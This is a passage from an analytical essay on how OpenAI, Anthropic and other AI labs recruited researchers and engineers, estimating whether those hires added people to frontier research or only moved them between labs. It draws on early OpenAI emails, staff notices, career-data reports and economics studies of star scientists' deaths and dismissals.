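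Brockman and Altman both had an interest in this story. High figures for rivals' offers helped Brockman persuade Musk to pay more, and Musk replied that they should go higher. Brockman presumably got many of the figures from the recruits themselves, who had their own reasons to round them up. Musk also had an interest, because he could claim more credit for OpenAI if its recruits were better. In court he said that he had recruited Sutskever while Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, repeatedly tried to keep him, according to Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

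Some independent evidence supports the largest figure, $6 million. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, found from a tax filing that OpenAI had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. According to Dice's *Artificial Intelligence Experts* (2018), Sutskever said then that he had turned down offers worth several times what he accepted and that others had done the same. His statement, made years before the lawsuit, is consistent with the $6 million figure, which is about three times his 2016 pay.

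The kind of job each recruit was offered matters more here than the exact amount. Even if FAIR offered Zaremba half as much, he would still have had a job there. Even if Google's offer to Sutskever was only a counter-offer, he would have done much the same research there without OpenAI. For these four recruits, *b* was nearly as large as *a*.

They are also the four whom rivals most wanted. Brockman called Goodfellow the best person at Google Brain and one of the top two scientists in the field whom OpenAI didn't yet have. The other was Alex Graves, whom he described as a DeepMind loyalist. Brockman seems to have overrated OpenAI, which had about ten staff, and Musk wrote the next day that DeepMind's talent was causing him "extreme mental stress". But Brockman's praise and Google's $6 million offer to keep Goodfellow both suggest that Google would have struggled to find another researcher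 like him. Google probably couldn't make up for losses like these by hiring replacements.

### What the mission was worth

OpenAI's founders said that people joined for the mission. On launch day, Altman told Musk that the team felt great and that, unfortunately for DeepMind, it didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. We can partly check the founders' claim by looking at who gave up money to join.

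Schulman joined on $175,000, less than DeepMind had offered, but the raise took him to $275,000. He also received the same Y Combinator stock as the other founders, a stake of 0.25 percent. Brockman valued a 0.12 percent stake at $125,000, so the founders' stake would be worth about $260,000 if he was measuring both in the same way. On that basis, OpenAI was paying Schulman roughly twice what DeepMind had offered, though part of that was stock he couldn't sell for years.

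Goodfellow told Brockman that money wasn't his main concern, but that he wanted to be able to buy a house near San Francisco. OpenAI paid him more than $800,000, including a signing bonus, for about ten months of work in 2016, according to a copy of Metz's article on dagblog. That was more than a full year's pay and stock at Google.

Zaremba and Sutskever both gave up a lot of money to join OpenAI. Zaremba's package, including stock, was about $700,000 a year less than FAIR had mentioned, and Sutskever gave up around $4 million. Tulloch worried about losing so much pay, and he seems not to have joined. The mission evidently mattered a great deal to Zaremba and Sutskever, but OpenAI also needed a lot of money. More than $7 million of the $11 million it spent in its first year went on salaries and benefits, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million*.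 Sutskever, Goodfellow and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, who was on leave from Berkeley and earned $425,000, together accounted for over $3.1 million.

It is also hard to know which part of OpenAI's mission appealed to early recruits. In January 2016, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Researchers who joined to publish freely could have done that at FAIR. FAIR didn't promise safety as OpenAI did, but nobody recorded how many recruits cared about that promise.

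The mission also attracted people working in other fields. The best-documented example is Brockman, who did the recruiting. In *My path to OpenAI*, he says he left Stripe thinking that safe human-level AI was the one problem he could happily work on for the rest of his life, though he wasn't sure the time was right or what he could contribute. He taught himself deep learning, mainly from a book by Michael Nielsen, who later suggested that the safety movement had helped create the labs.

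In June 2015 Brockman told Altman that he planned to start an AI company within a year. Altman said his own project was meant "to build safe human-level AI", and Brockman decided at once that Altman was the partner he wanted. He thought very few people would dare to state such a goal.

Without OpenAI, Brockman would probably have run an AI start-up. It is doubtful that the start-up would have done frontier research, since most AI start-ups in 2016 applied known methods to a product, and he had not yet found a team with a more ambitious aim. He would have entered AI anyway, but OpenAI probably changed the kind of AI work he did.

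### The people on the staff notices

Rival offers are on record for only a few of OpenAI's first staff. Nearly everyone else appears in the four announcements of new staff that OpenAI published up to January 2017. That month's *Team update* gave the total as 45 people and briefly described 15 newcomers. One of them, Yaroslav Bulatov, came from Google Brain, three came from universities, and 11 came from other companies, including Dropbox, Palantir, Facebook and the satellite company Planet Labs. OpenAI also listed seven former interns who had joined full-time.

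The earlier notices add 15 people. In spring 2016, OpenAI's *Team++* introduced Goodfellow and three other deep learning specialists. That May, Brockman's *Team update* welcomed eight people, two of them already counted among January's former interns. In August, OpenAI announced five hires, including Dario Amodei, and Popular Science's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Continues To Poach Talent* named the employer each had left.

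| Notice | Google Brain | Universities | Other companies | Last employer not given | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2016 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| May 2016 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| August 2016 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| January 2017 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
| All four | 3 | 4 | 18 | 5 | 30 |

Goodfellow counts under Google Brain because Brockman's email names it as his employer. Adding the nine founders and seven former interns to these 30 makes 46 people, one more than OpenAI said it had in January 2017. A few people had presumably left by then, and the notices may have missed others, but the notices seem to cover almost the whole staff.

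Eighteen of the 30 came from companies other than Google Brain, and most of those 18 were software engineers. They would still be the largest group if all five people whose last employer isn't given had come from rival labs. Neither view of the labs' hiring predicts that this group would be the largest, because people who think the labs drew newcomers in usually have academics in mind, and people who think the labs only moved researchers around have Google and Facebook's research teams in mind.

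Some had worked on AI recently. Scott Gray had made deep-learning software run faster at Nervana Systems, Zain Shah had led deep-learning work at Clara Labs, Peter Welinder had managed machine-learning teams at Dropbox, and Szymon Sidor had worked at two AI start-ups, Vicarious and MetaMind. They would probably have kept working on AI without OpenAI, though perhaps not at the frontier. Three others, a journalist, a designer and someone in operations, would not have done research at any employer.

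OpenAI described little or no recent AI work for the remaining 11 technical people. Christopher Berner, for example, had worked on database software at Facebook, and Alex Ray had built encrypted radios for satellites. Two of the 11, however, had built systems for reading documents.

Two of the 11 had trained in AI and left the field before OpenAI brought them back. Bob McGrew was a doctoral candidate in Stanford's AI laboratory before spending ten years at Palantir, the data-analysis company. Jie Tang worked on autonomous helicopters in Abbeel's laboratory at Berkeley before spending almost five years on file storage at Dropbox.

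### What engineers add to the count

The accounting rule is simpler for these 11 than for people from Google. Dropbox did no frontier research on file storage, so whether it replaced Tang does not affect the field, and the term *c* is zero.

Four early staff left Google's AI research: Sutskever, Goodfellow, Amodei and Bulatov. With the invented values from the first section, each produces 1 unit at OpenAI and would have produced 0.9 at Google, so together they add 0.4. If Google replaced all four with newcomers producing 0.5 units each, the total is 2.4. Eleven engineers new to AI, also producing 0.5 units each, would add 5.5 if none would otherwise have done frontier work, and about 2.8 if half would have done the same work at another lab. Even the lower figure is slightly more than the 2.4 from the four Google researchers and their replacements.

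This depends on an engineer being worth half as much as Goodfellow, which many people at OpenAI would have disputed in 2016. Sutskever told Musk that February that AI lacked key ideas, that "powerful ideas are produced by top people" and that large computer clusters mattered less. By June 2017 he was telling Musk that 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI was then using more than 1,000 processor cores in each experiment to train a program to play the video game Dota 2. People who had built large systems at Facebook or Dropbox were well suited to making all those machines work together. If Sutskever's later view was right, the engineers mattered much more than their reputations in AI suggested.

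Sutskever's emails to Musk also cast some doubt on how much the people from Google could achieve at first. In July 2017 OpenAI had 55 staff and 600 graphics processors, while Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 processors. He was asking Musk for more hardware, so he had a reason to exaggerate the gap, but anyone who left Brain for OpenAI certainly gave up a lot of computing power. Some of them may have achieved less at OpenAI in those years than they would have at Google.

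Sutskever wrote that an academic lab could compete with Google "in the old days" because nobody could yet use hundreds of processors on a single experiment. By mid-2017 a competitive lab needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. A doctoral student who joined OpenAI in early 2016 could therefore have done frontier research at her university for another year or so, and *b* for her was fairly high. By 2018 *b* was much lower, so a similar recruit who joined then counts as a larger addition to the field.

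OpenAI's open publication also reduced the difference between working there and working at a rival. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used an OpenAI algorithm to teach simulated figures parkour. The algorithm was an early version of PPO, a trial-and-error learning method developed at OpenAI by Schulman, whom DeepMind had failed to hire, and his colleagues.

### What the engineers would have done otherwise

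Many engineers were becoming interested in AI at the time, which weakens the case that OpenAI drew new people into frontier research. Brockman noticed mounting excitement on technology websites in 2015. Someone like Tang, with a background in robotics, might have joined a self-driving car company in 2016, which would not count as frontier research, or Google Brain in 2017, which would. If he had joined Google Brain, OpenAI would get credit for only a year or two of his frontier work.

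However, an established research lab probably would not have recruited these people the way OpenAI did. Brockman came from Stripe, where Ludwig Pettersson and Jonas Schneider, both named in his May 2016 notice, had also worked. A new lab with no reputation hires through its founders' friends, and Brockman's friends were mostly in software. Google Brain had less need to hire from outside, since Google already employed thousands of engineers who could transfer.

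On launch day, Musk advised the founders to look for brilliant people who hadn't finished their degrees and to hire them before they made a breakthrough. The seven former interns who joined OpenAI full-time were mostly students, such as Jonathan Ho of Stanford and Rocky Duan of Berkeley. Google and Facebook were recruiting the same students. Brockman wrote in an email that OpenAI paid interns $9,000 a month, compared with about $11,000 at Google, and that it may have lost one candidate over the difference. Interns who were already studying deep learning would very likely have found frontier work elsewhere. A summer at OpenAI may have drawn the others into the field, such as Catherine Olsson, whose research had been in neuroscience and psychology.

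### Kaplan, Brown and Pachocki

Averages can mislead if a few people did most of the important work. Gwern credited OpenAI's early success to five people, who came from mixed backgrounds. Sutskever and Amodei came from Google. Alec Radford was already in the field and well known for a neural network that generated images. Paul Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley who had won prizes for work on the theory of algorithms and had written a great deal about AI safety. Without OpenAI he might have taken an academic job or done safety research at a small institute, and neither would have involved training large models.

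The fifth, Jared Kaplan, appears in none of the staff notices, partly because they end in January 2017. He also kept his post as a physicist at Johns Hopkins while he worked with OpenAI, so a record of job changes would miss him. The 2020 paper on scaling laws required training a great many models, which a physicist could hardly have done on a university's budget.

Without OpenAI, Kaplan would most likely have stayed in physics for at least some years, so he is one of the clearest cases of a researcher it drew into frontier work. Others might have made the scaling laws finding without him, since Baidu's researchers already had an earlier version of it and other physicists were becoming interested in neural networks.

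Tom Brown's earlier work was further from AI research. When OpenAI introduced him in January 2017, he had been co-founder and chief technology officer of Grouper, a start-up that used Facebook data to match people to meet in person. Before that he had helped build MoPub, a mobile advertising system. He was first author of the 2020 GPT-3 paper and later left with others to found Anthropic.

Nothing in Brown's background suggests that Google Brain or FAIR was competing for him in 2016, and his most likely alternative was another start-up. He had studied computational cognitive science at MIT, so he might have come to AI on his own once it became fashionable, as many engineers did after 2020. Without him, someone else at OpenAI would presumably have led the engineering for GPT-3, perhaps more slowly. That limits how much of GPT-3 can be attributed to hiring him, but his replacement might just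 as easily have been another engineer OpenAI had drawn into AI.

Jakub Pachocki had just finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University on the theory of optimisation, and had helped invent the fastest known method for solving certain systems of equations. In 2024 he succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist. He had won Google's Code Jam contest, and several others whom OpenAI hired in 2016 had also excelled at competitive programming. Their careers are a fair guide to his alternatives. Filip Wolski, a winner of the international olympiad for school-age programmers, came to OpenAI from high-frequency trading at Teza. Rafał Józefowicz had gone from programming contests into finance before he took up deep learning.

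Pachocki could also have become a professor of theoretical computer science or joined Google, where he might have worked on search or advertising algorithms. These were excellent careers for someone with his record, but in 2016 none would have led him directly to training large neural networks.

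## Whom Anthropic and today's OpenAI hire

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, resigned at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with six others who had worked for OpenAI. Two of them, Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan, are among the clearest cases of people whom OpenAI brought into frontier research. Kaplan had been a consultant there and had worked on scaling laws with Sam McCandlish, another of the founders. The other three were Chris Olah, who had run the team that studied what goes on inside neural networks, Jack Clark, who had directed policy, and Amodei's sister Daniela.

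Anthropic therefore began by moving people from one frontier lab to another. Their jobs before OpenAI show how they had entered the field. Kaplan and McCandlish were physicists from universities. Dario Amodei and Olah came from Google Brain, Daniela Amodei from Stripe, Brown from start-ups and Clark from journalism. If OpenAI is credited with drawing Kaplan into the field, crediting Anthropic as well would count him twice.

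A public tally of safety-minded people who left OpenAI lists 13 who went to Anthropic, including the seven founders. Its compiler relied on LinkedIn profiles and similar sources, had almost no inside information about OpenAI, and tracked new arrivals less carefully than departures. OpenAI's main team for alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) had seven members at the time of the split. When the tally appeared, four were still at OpenAI and none had gone to Anthropic. So the people who left for Anthropic were mostly engineers, builders of large models and policy staff, many of whom cared about safety but didn't have it in their job titles.

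Anthropic's founders might have left OpenAI even if they had not started Anthropic. People who followed the split describe a serious disagreement with OpenAI's leaders, mostly about safety, and a wider departure of staff who shared the concern. Some joined Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and Paul Christiano, who had led the alignment team, set up on his own. If some of Anthropic's founders would also have stopped building large models, Anthropic kept them in frontier research. The accounting rule treats that the same as drawing someone in, since *b* is close to zero in both cases. But Brown could also have gone to Google, in which case *b* was nearly as large as *a*. No list of rival offers like Brockman's has become public for that winter.

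OpenAI filled some of its vacancies. It hired Jan Leike from DeepMind to lead its alignment team, which left a vacancy at DeepMind, and in 2024 he left for Anthropic. All three labs employed him within four years, but his moves between them added no researchers to the field.

### Who is winning staff from whom

Most evidence on hiring since ChatGPT's release comes from companies that sell or use career data. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles, reported in May that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Three months later, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were each adding engineers two to three times as fast as they lost them.

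In August 2026 Zeki Data, a British company, compiled more recent figures from public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. The other 40 percent went elsewhere, some to start their own companies. Zeki Data (2025) advertises its data as the most accurate of their kind ever created, but outsiders can't easily check this claim.

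| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepMind | Meta | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff still there after two years | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% | SignalFire |
| Engineers hired for each one lost, mid-2025 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | | 2 to 3 | SignalFire |
| Researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one lost | 22 (2025) | 5.7 (2025) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 (2025) | Nolan |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | 152% | 97% | 27% | | Nolan |

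The second and third rows give similar figures for Meta but very different ones for Anthropic, though they appear to measure the same thing. One likely reason is job titles. SignalFire counted people whose titles match standard engineering jobs and left out ambiguous titles. Zeki included "member of technical staff", the title that Anthropic and OpenAI give many of their researchers and engineers. If SignalFire left it out, it missed much of Anthropic's technical workforce. The periods also differ, since SignalFire published in August 2025 and Zeki's ratio covers the whole year.

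The growth figures allow a rough check of the ratio of hires to departures. If Anthropic started a year with 100 researchers and engineers and grew by 152 percent, to 252, then at 22 hires per departure it hired about 159 people and lost 7. At three hires per departure, it hired 228 and lost 76, or three quarters of its starting staff. Losing that many is inconsistent with SignalFire's own finding that 80 percent of Anthropic's staff stay for two years, which implies that about one in ten leaves each year. At that rate, an average staff of 176 would have about 18 departures, or about 9 hires per departure.

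The same calculation for OpenAI, with 97 percent growth and 67 percent retention, gives a ratio between 4 and 5, fairly close to Zeki's 5.7. These estimates are crude because the growth rates are averages over several years and the retention figures cover all staff, not only technical staff. Even so, they suggest that 2 to 3 is too low for Anthropic and that 22 may be too high.

An arrivals-to-departures ratio also depends heavily on growth. If Anthropic had lost the same 7 people but grown by only 27 percent, as DeepMind did, its ratio would have been about 5. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in 2026, but some of that fall is to be expected at any employer large and old enough for many of its staff to be ready to move.

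The labs' sizes also complicate SignalFire's 8 to 1 ratio. SignalFire's wording suggests that it compared each engineer's chances of moving, but it may have only counted moves. If OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to switch, four would go to Anthropic for each one who went to OpenAI. A count of 8 to 1 would then mean that OpenAI's engineers were only twice as likely to switch as Anthropic's. Larger employers also have more vacancies, which has the opposite effect on the ratio. Without the number of engineers and vacancies at each lab, one can't tell how much of the ratio reflects Anthropic's appeal. The ratio also doesn't show whether, for example, 40 people moved or 400.

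### Why they move

People's reasons for joining Anthropic are indirect evidence of what they would have done otherwise. Someone who joins because they care about safety might have left frontier research if Anthropic didn't exist, whereas someone who joins for the money would probably have kept doing the same work at DeepMind or Meta.

In 2024, safety seemed to matter in hiring. Leike resigned from OpenAI in May, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and within weeks took a job at Anthropic that sounded almost identical to his old one. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took this as a sign that a lab's position on safety was starting to affect recruitment. In October, recruiters and investors told Business Insider that OpenAI's power struggles, and a dispute among its workers about how to develop AI, were making its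 technical staff easier to hire. According to the same article, people at OpenAI were asking "How do I get into Anthropic?", but this came from a partner at one of Anthropic's investors.

Even the reporting from that period mixes safety with other attractions. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, mentions Anthropic's commitment to safety alongside autonomy, flexible work and the popularity of its Claude models with developers. SignalFire attributes the 8 to 1 figure to Anthropic's culture, its lack of "title politics" and its product, but not to safety. The retention figures don't support the safety explanation much either, since Anthropic kept 80 percent of its people for two years and DeepMind, by then part of one of the world's largest companies, kept 78 percent.

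By 2026 the reported motives for moving were mostly unrelated to safety. Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Fortune that colleagues were leaving because of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the race, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited in Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. Meta, whose AI lab did not start with a safety mission, hired nearly as many of DeepMind's leavers as Anthropic did, which also suggests that money was a major motive.

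Zeki's researchers also pointed to limits on publication. In 2025 DeepMind tightened its internal review of papers and imposed a six-month delay on some papers about generative AI. One former DeepMind engineer said that people who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products for Google. These complaints help explain why researchers left DeepMind, but they do less to explain why any chose OpenAI, where former employees had similar ones. Miles Brundage, who had led work on preparing for AGI, left OpenAI in 2024 partly because of growing limits on what he could publish, Fortune (2024) reported. An unnamed former employee quoted by OODA Loop said that people at OpenAI who like research had to do product work. Anyone who left DeepMind mainly to publish freely would have done better at a university, and it would be useful to know how many went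 to one.

Researchers also want computing power, which tends to keep them at the biggest employers. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, took about 20 OpenAI staff with her when she started Thinking Machines Lab. By January 2026 several of them had gone back to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) suggested that such young labs may struggle to get enough chips for research and suffer from having no product on the market. Each person who returned appears in OpenAI's records as both a departure and an arrival, though the number of researchers in the field did not change. Their return also implies that if Anthropic had never opened, its researchers would have had strong reasons to choose another employer with plenty of chips. All such employers do frontier research.

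Researchers' reasons for moving between labs are often unknown. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Nobel-winning AI scientist John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind*, he had not made his reason clear.

The field can also lose some research when a researcher moves between labs. DeepMind has reportedly enforced non-compete clauses that stop some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months, during which they receive full pay but don't work. With the invented values from the first section, a researcher who produces 0.9 units a year at DeepMind and 1 unit at Anthropic adds 0.1 a year by moving. If she first spends a year not working, the field needs nine years to make up the lost 0.9 units.

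### Where OpenAI's newer staff worked before

The labs hire from each other, but that alone could not explain their growth. Several counts of OpenAI employees' previous employers give different results.

The earliest count of OpenAI employees' previous employers dates from February 2023, according to Business Today (2023). LeadGenius, a company that sells business contact data, and Punks & Pinstripes, a club for executives, looked up 736 OpenAI employees. Punks & Pinstripes' *OPEN AI Is Big Tech's Entrepreneur Exodus* gives 59 from Google, 34 from Meta, 15 from Apple, 14 from Dropbox and 11 from Amazon. LeadGenius' *How OpenAI poached top tier AI talent* gives 124 from Google for the same 736 people. Perhaps 59 came directly from Google and 124 had worked there at some point, but neither page explains the difference. Former Google employees therefore made up either 8 or 17 percent of the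 736.

By 2026 Google's share was higher. Business Insider studied OpenAI's hiring from 2023 onwards using data from Live Data Technologies, which tracks people's jobs. About a quarter of the hires came from Google, and nearly half came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*. The data cover 1,300 LinkedIn profiles up to March 2026, according to Yu. OpenAI grew from about 1,000 people to more than 4,000 in that time, so the data miss many recruits.

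These figures are easier to reconcile than the ones on departures because LeadGenius counted everyone who worked at OpenAI in early 2023, while Live Data Technologies counted people hired afterwards. If 8 to 17 percent of the first 1,000 staff and a quarter of the next 3,000 came from Google, then 21 to 23 percent of the whole company would now be former Google employees, ignoring departures. The rise is roughly what one would expect as OpenAI turned from a research lab into a company that builds and sells products.

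The share of OpenAI staff who had worked at Meta rose too. The Information counted about 630 former Meta staff at OpenAI three years after ChatGPT's launch, roughly a fifth of its 3,000 employees, compared with 5 percent in the LeadGenius data. The Information included anyone who had ever worked at Meta, even if they had done something else since, so the real increase is probably smaller.

Neither company's share is much evidence of OpenAI's particular appeal, because any new lab would have found it hard to avoid hiring from Google. Wayt found in *Elon Musk's xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent* that xAI hired at least 40 former Google employees after Musk formed it in 2023. Pasricha, in *Google Is the Training Ground for Other AI Companies*, traced many leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, back to Google Brain and DeepMind. To judge whether a safety-motivated lab recruits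 unusually well from Google, one would need to compare the share of Google's researchers who left for it with the share who left for labs without such a mission.

"Google" is also too broad a category here, since it includes people like the advertising engineer in the first section, who may never have done AI research. Punks & Pinstripes noted that many people in its data had worked on secondary products in places such as X, where Google Brain began. They count as recruits from Big Tech, but some had never trained a large model, and OpenAI may have drawn them into the field as it did Jie Tang, who came from Dropbox.

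### The people missing from the counts

None of these data sets shows how many people went straight from a university to Anthropic or OpenAI. Several lists rank the universities where OpenAI's staff studied, with Stanford at the top. Sánchez Baquedano's *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (2025) uses one such list to say that most of OpenAI's talent comes from Stanford and the University of California. But such a list counts an engineer under Stanford even if they graduated in 2008 and spent 15 years at Google before joining OpenAI. Briefly's *New ranking* summarises another of these lists and adds that the data don't cover OpenAI's whole workforce.

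LeadGenius classified 389 of its 736 people as coming from technology companies and 39 from finance. It published nothing about the other 308, or 42 percent. Some must have come from universities, others from start-ups, hospitals or government, and a few may have had incomplete profiles. This is a large gap for this question, because people new to frontier research are especially likely to be in it.

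SignalFire found that new graduates made up 7 percent of hires at the largest technology companies in 2024 and under 6 percent at start-ups, but it has no such figures for the labs. At the start-ups' rate, fewer than 180 of the 3,000 people who joined OpenAI after 2022 would have come straight from university. The true number could well be higher, because research labs want people with doctorates more than most start-ups do. SignalFire also found a notable number of engineers without any degree at Anthropic, which fits better with hiring from ordinary software work than from university laboratories.

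Many of OpenAI's new hires don't do research. Lightcast, which tracks job advertisements, found that general research roles fell from 23 percent of OpenAI's postings in 2021 to 4.4 percent in 2024, according to OODA Loop. The number of research postings would have stayed about the same if OpenAI advertised five times as many jobs in 2024. In March 2026, GSMinfo's *OpenAI планує подвоїти штат до кінця 2026 року* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI wanted to grow from 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of the year, hiring for research, products, engineering and direct sales. A salesperson hired from Microsoft is new to the frontier labs but adds nothing to frontier research, so growth in a lab's total headcount greatly overstates how much the lab adds to that research.

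### What the growth implies

Zeki's figures avoid part of this problem because they leave out sales staff, managers and interns. In 2025 Meta hired 3 researchers and advanced engineers for each one it lost, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22. DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026 and was presumably no lower the year before. The four therefore hired at least twice as many people as they lost. Even if everyone who left one of them joined another, at least half of their hires must have come from somewhere else.

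The share from elsewhere must have been larger, because two in five of DeepMind's leavers did not join any of the other three. Yu reports, from the same Live Data Technologies figures, that most people who leave OpenAI go to smaller start-ups, investment firms or universities. So the labs were not just exchanging the same people.

"Somewhere else" includes the rest of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, smaller AI companies such as Mistral, and universities. Some of these recruits were already doing frontier research, but nobody has published the proportion. Large technology companies are the biggest recorded source of OpenAI's staff, and SignalFire names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Stripe as the main companies that AI labs recruit from. Researchers who were already training large models at those companies only changed employers. Most technical staff there are software engineers, though,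 and for them joining OpenAI or Anthropic may have been their first frontier work. By 2025 they could probably have found something similar at Google or Meta if neither lab had existed.

The growth also suggests that rivals replaced the people they lost. DeepMind's research and engineering staff grew by 27 percent a year while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were hiring from it. The number of its specialists in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data rose, although their share of the staff fell. Zeki reported a net loss of these specialists because they made up 19.2 percent of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months and 15.6 percent of those who joined. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 departures it lost about 19 of these specialists and hired about 31. The newcomers may have been less experienced than the people they replaced,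 and some may have come from other parts of Google, where they could already have been training large models.

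## What studies of other sciences say about replacing leading researchers

Companies that lost researchers usually hired others, but head counts don't measure whether the new people achieved as much as those who left, or how well the remaining colleagues did afterward. Economists have studied these questions in other sciences, mostly by tracking what happened after leading scientists died or governments expelled them.

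### Why economists study deaths and dismissals

Ordinary job moves are poor evidence of how much a researcher mattered to her old team. If a Google team publishes less after one of its members goes to OpenAI, her departure may have hurt the team, or she may have left because the team was already running out of ideas. A scientist's sudden death or expulsion by a government has nothing to do with the prospects of her subject, so what happens afterward is a better test of how replaceable she was.

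To estimate what would have happened if the researcher had stayed, the economists find similar scientists who did not lose a colleague and compare how the two groups' output changed over the same years. If a dead biologist's co-authors publish 10 percent less than before and the comparison group publishes 2 percent less, the death accounts for a fall of about 8 percent.

### What co-authors lose

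Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, applied this method to 112 American life scientists from roughly the top 5 percent of their profession who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger. They traced 5,267 of these scientists' co-authors, who all held posts at American medical schools. They matched nearly all of the co-authors with researchers at a similar career stage, with similar publication records, who had co-authored papers with living stars.

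After the star's death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8 percent relative to the matched group, with each paper weighted by how often researchers cite its journal. Output excluding papers written with the star still fell by about 5 percent, so the co-authors lost more than the joint papers they would have written. The fall took three or four years to become clear, and the economists found no sign of recovery.

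Most of these people were not working on a project with the star, and their last joint paper was on average more than nine years old. The economists think the co-authors lost a source of ideas, because those who worked on the subjects closest to the star's lost more than twice as much as the others. Co-authors at the same institution did no worse than those elsewhere. Co-authors of stars who sat on government funding panels also did no worse than others, which counts against the idea that the stars had mainly helped their friends get grants.

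The co-authors of the most heavily cited stars lost about 11 percent. The co-authors of the other stars lost about 3 percent, too little to distinguish from no change. The difference between the two groups is only weakly significant, but it fits the earlier point that gaps in ability are much larger at the top of a ranking than further down. Even the less-cited stars were among the best in their profession, so losing an ordinary colleague presumably has very little effect on her co-authors.

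### Who fills the gap

The study covered only people who had written papers with the star, so it couldn't show whether the whole field suffered. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) later examined whole fields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and used a National Library of Medicine search tool to find articles on the same subjects as the papers from each star's last five years. They treated each group of related articles as one narrow field, and compared the 3,076 fields that lost a star with 31,142 similar fields whose star was still alive.

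After a star scientist died, her former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published about 9 percent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the field's papers, so the total rose by about 5 percent, though the margin of error includes no change. These counts leave out the star's own papers, so a field may still have ended up slightly smaller than if she had lived.

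The loss to collaborators therefore differs from the loss to the field, and people in the field are likely to notice only the first. A manager at Google Brain who lost a researcher to OpenAI could see the rest of the team struggling, but would have been less likely to notice a physicist elsewhere taking up the same problem a year later.

Most of the people who filled the gap were outsiders who had published little or nothing in the field before, not the star's rivals within it. They worked on the field's main questions but drew on different and more recent research. Judged by citations, their work was also good. The number of papers by non-collaborators among the most cited 1 percent of their year rose by nearly 40 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

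The stars seem to have put outsiders off by their presence alone. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on a government grant panel, and only three more had been journal editors, so hardly any could have blocked newcomers directly. Outsiders arrived in the largest numbers where the star had been most heavily cited. Fewer seem to have come where the star's former collaborators still influenced grants or journals, although some of those differences could be due to chance.

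The newcomers' total output did not rise. They wrote papers in the star's field instead of their own, which changed the mix of life sciences research but did not add to it. Whether a similar shift in AI would count as growth depends on which field is measured. The accounting rule counts only frontier work, so a medical imaging specialist who switches to large language models adds to frontier research even if she publishes no more than before. Machine learning as a whole gains only to the extent that she does better work on the new subject.

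### The German dismissals

Those American scientists died one at a time, but German universities dismissed about 1,100 of their 7,266 researchers within two years of a law the Nazi government passed in April 1933. The law expelled Jews and political opponents from the civil service, to which most German professors belonged. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, collected records of every physicist, chemist and mathematician at the 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Between 13 and 18 percent of them lost their posts, including Albert Einstein. Some departments lost several people and others nobody, so he could compare the scientists who remained in each.

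Losing colleagues in the same department made no measurable difference to a scientist's output, even when they worked in the same speciality. But losing one co-author of average quality reduced output by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry, and losing a better one reduced it further. Scientists who had not written with the dismissed person in the previous four years were unaffected, unlike the American life scientists, whose output fell even when the joint work was long over. In the published version, *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) reports that even very distinguished scientists had no effect on the output of colleagues in their departments.

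Waldinger found that German professors did not publish less after losing brilliant colleagues who worked nearby, which counts against the view that OpenAI mattered because it put certain people in the same building. His results suggest that gathering talented people does little unless they also work together. The early staff of OpenAI did so on projects such as the Dota 2 program. Researchers who train a large model together are more like co-authors than colleagues who only share a building, since each depends on code and experiments from the others.

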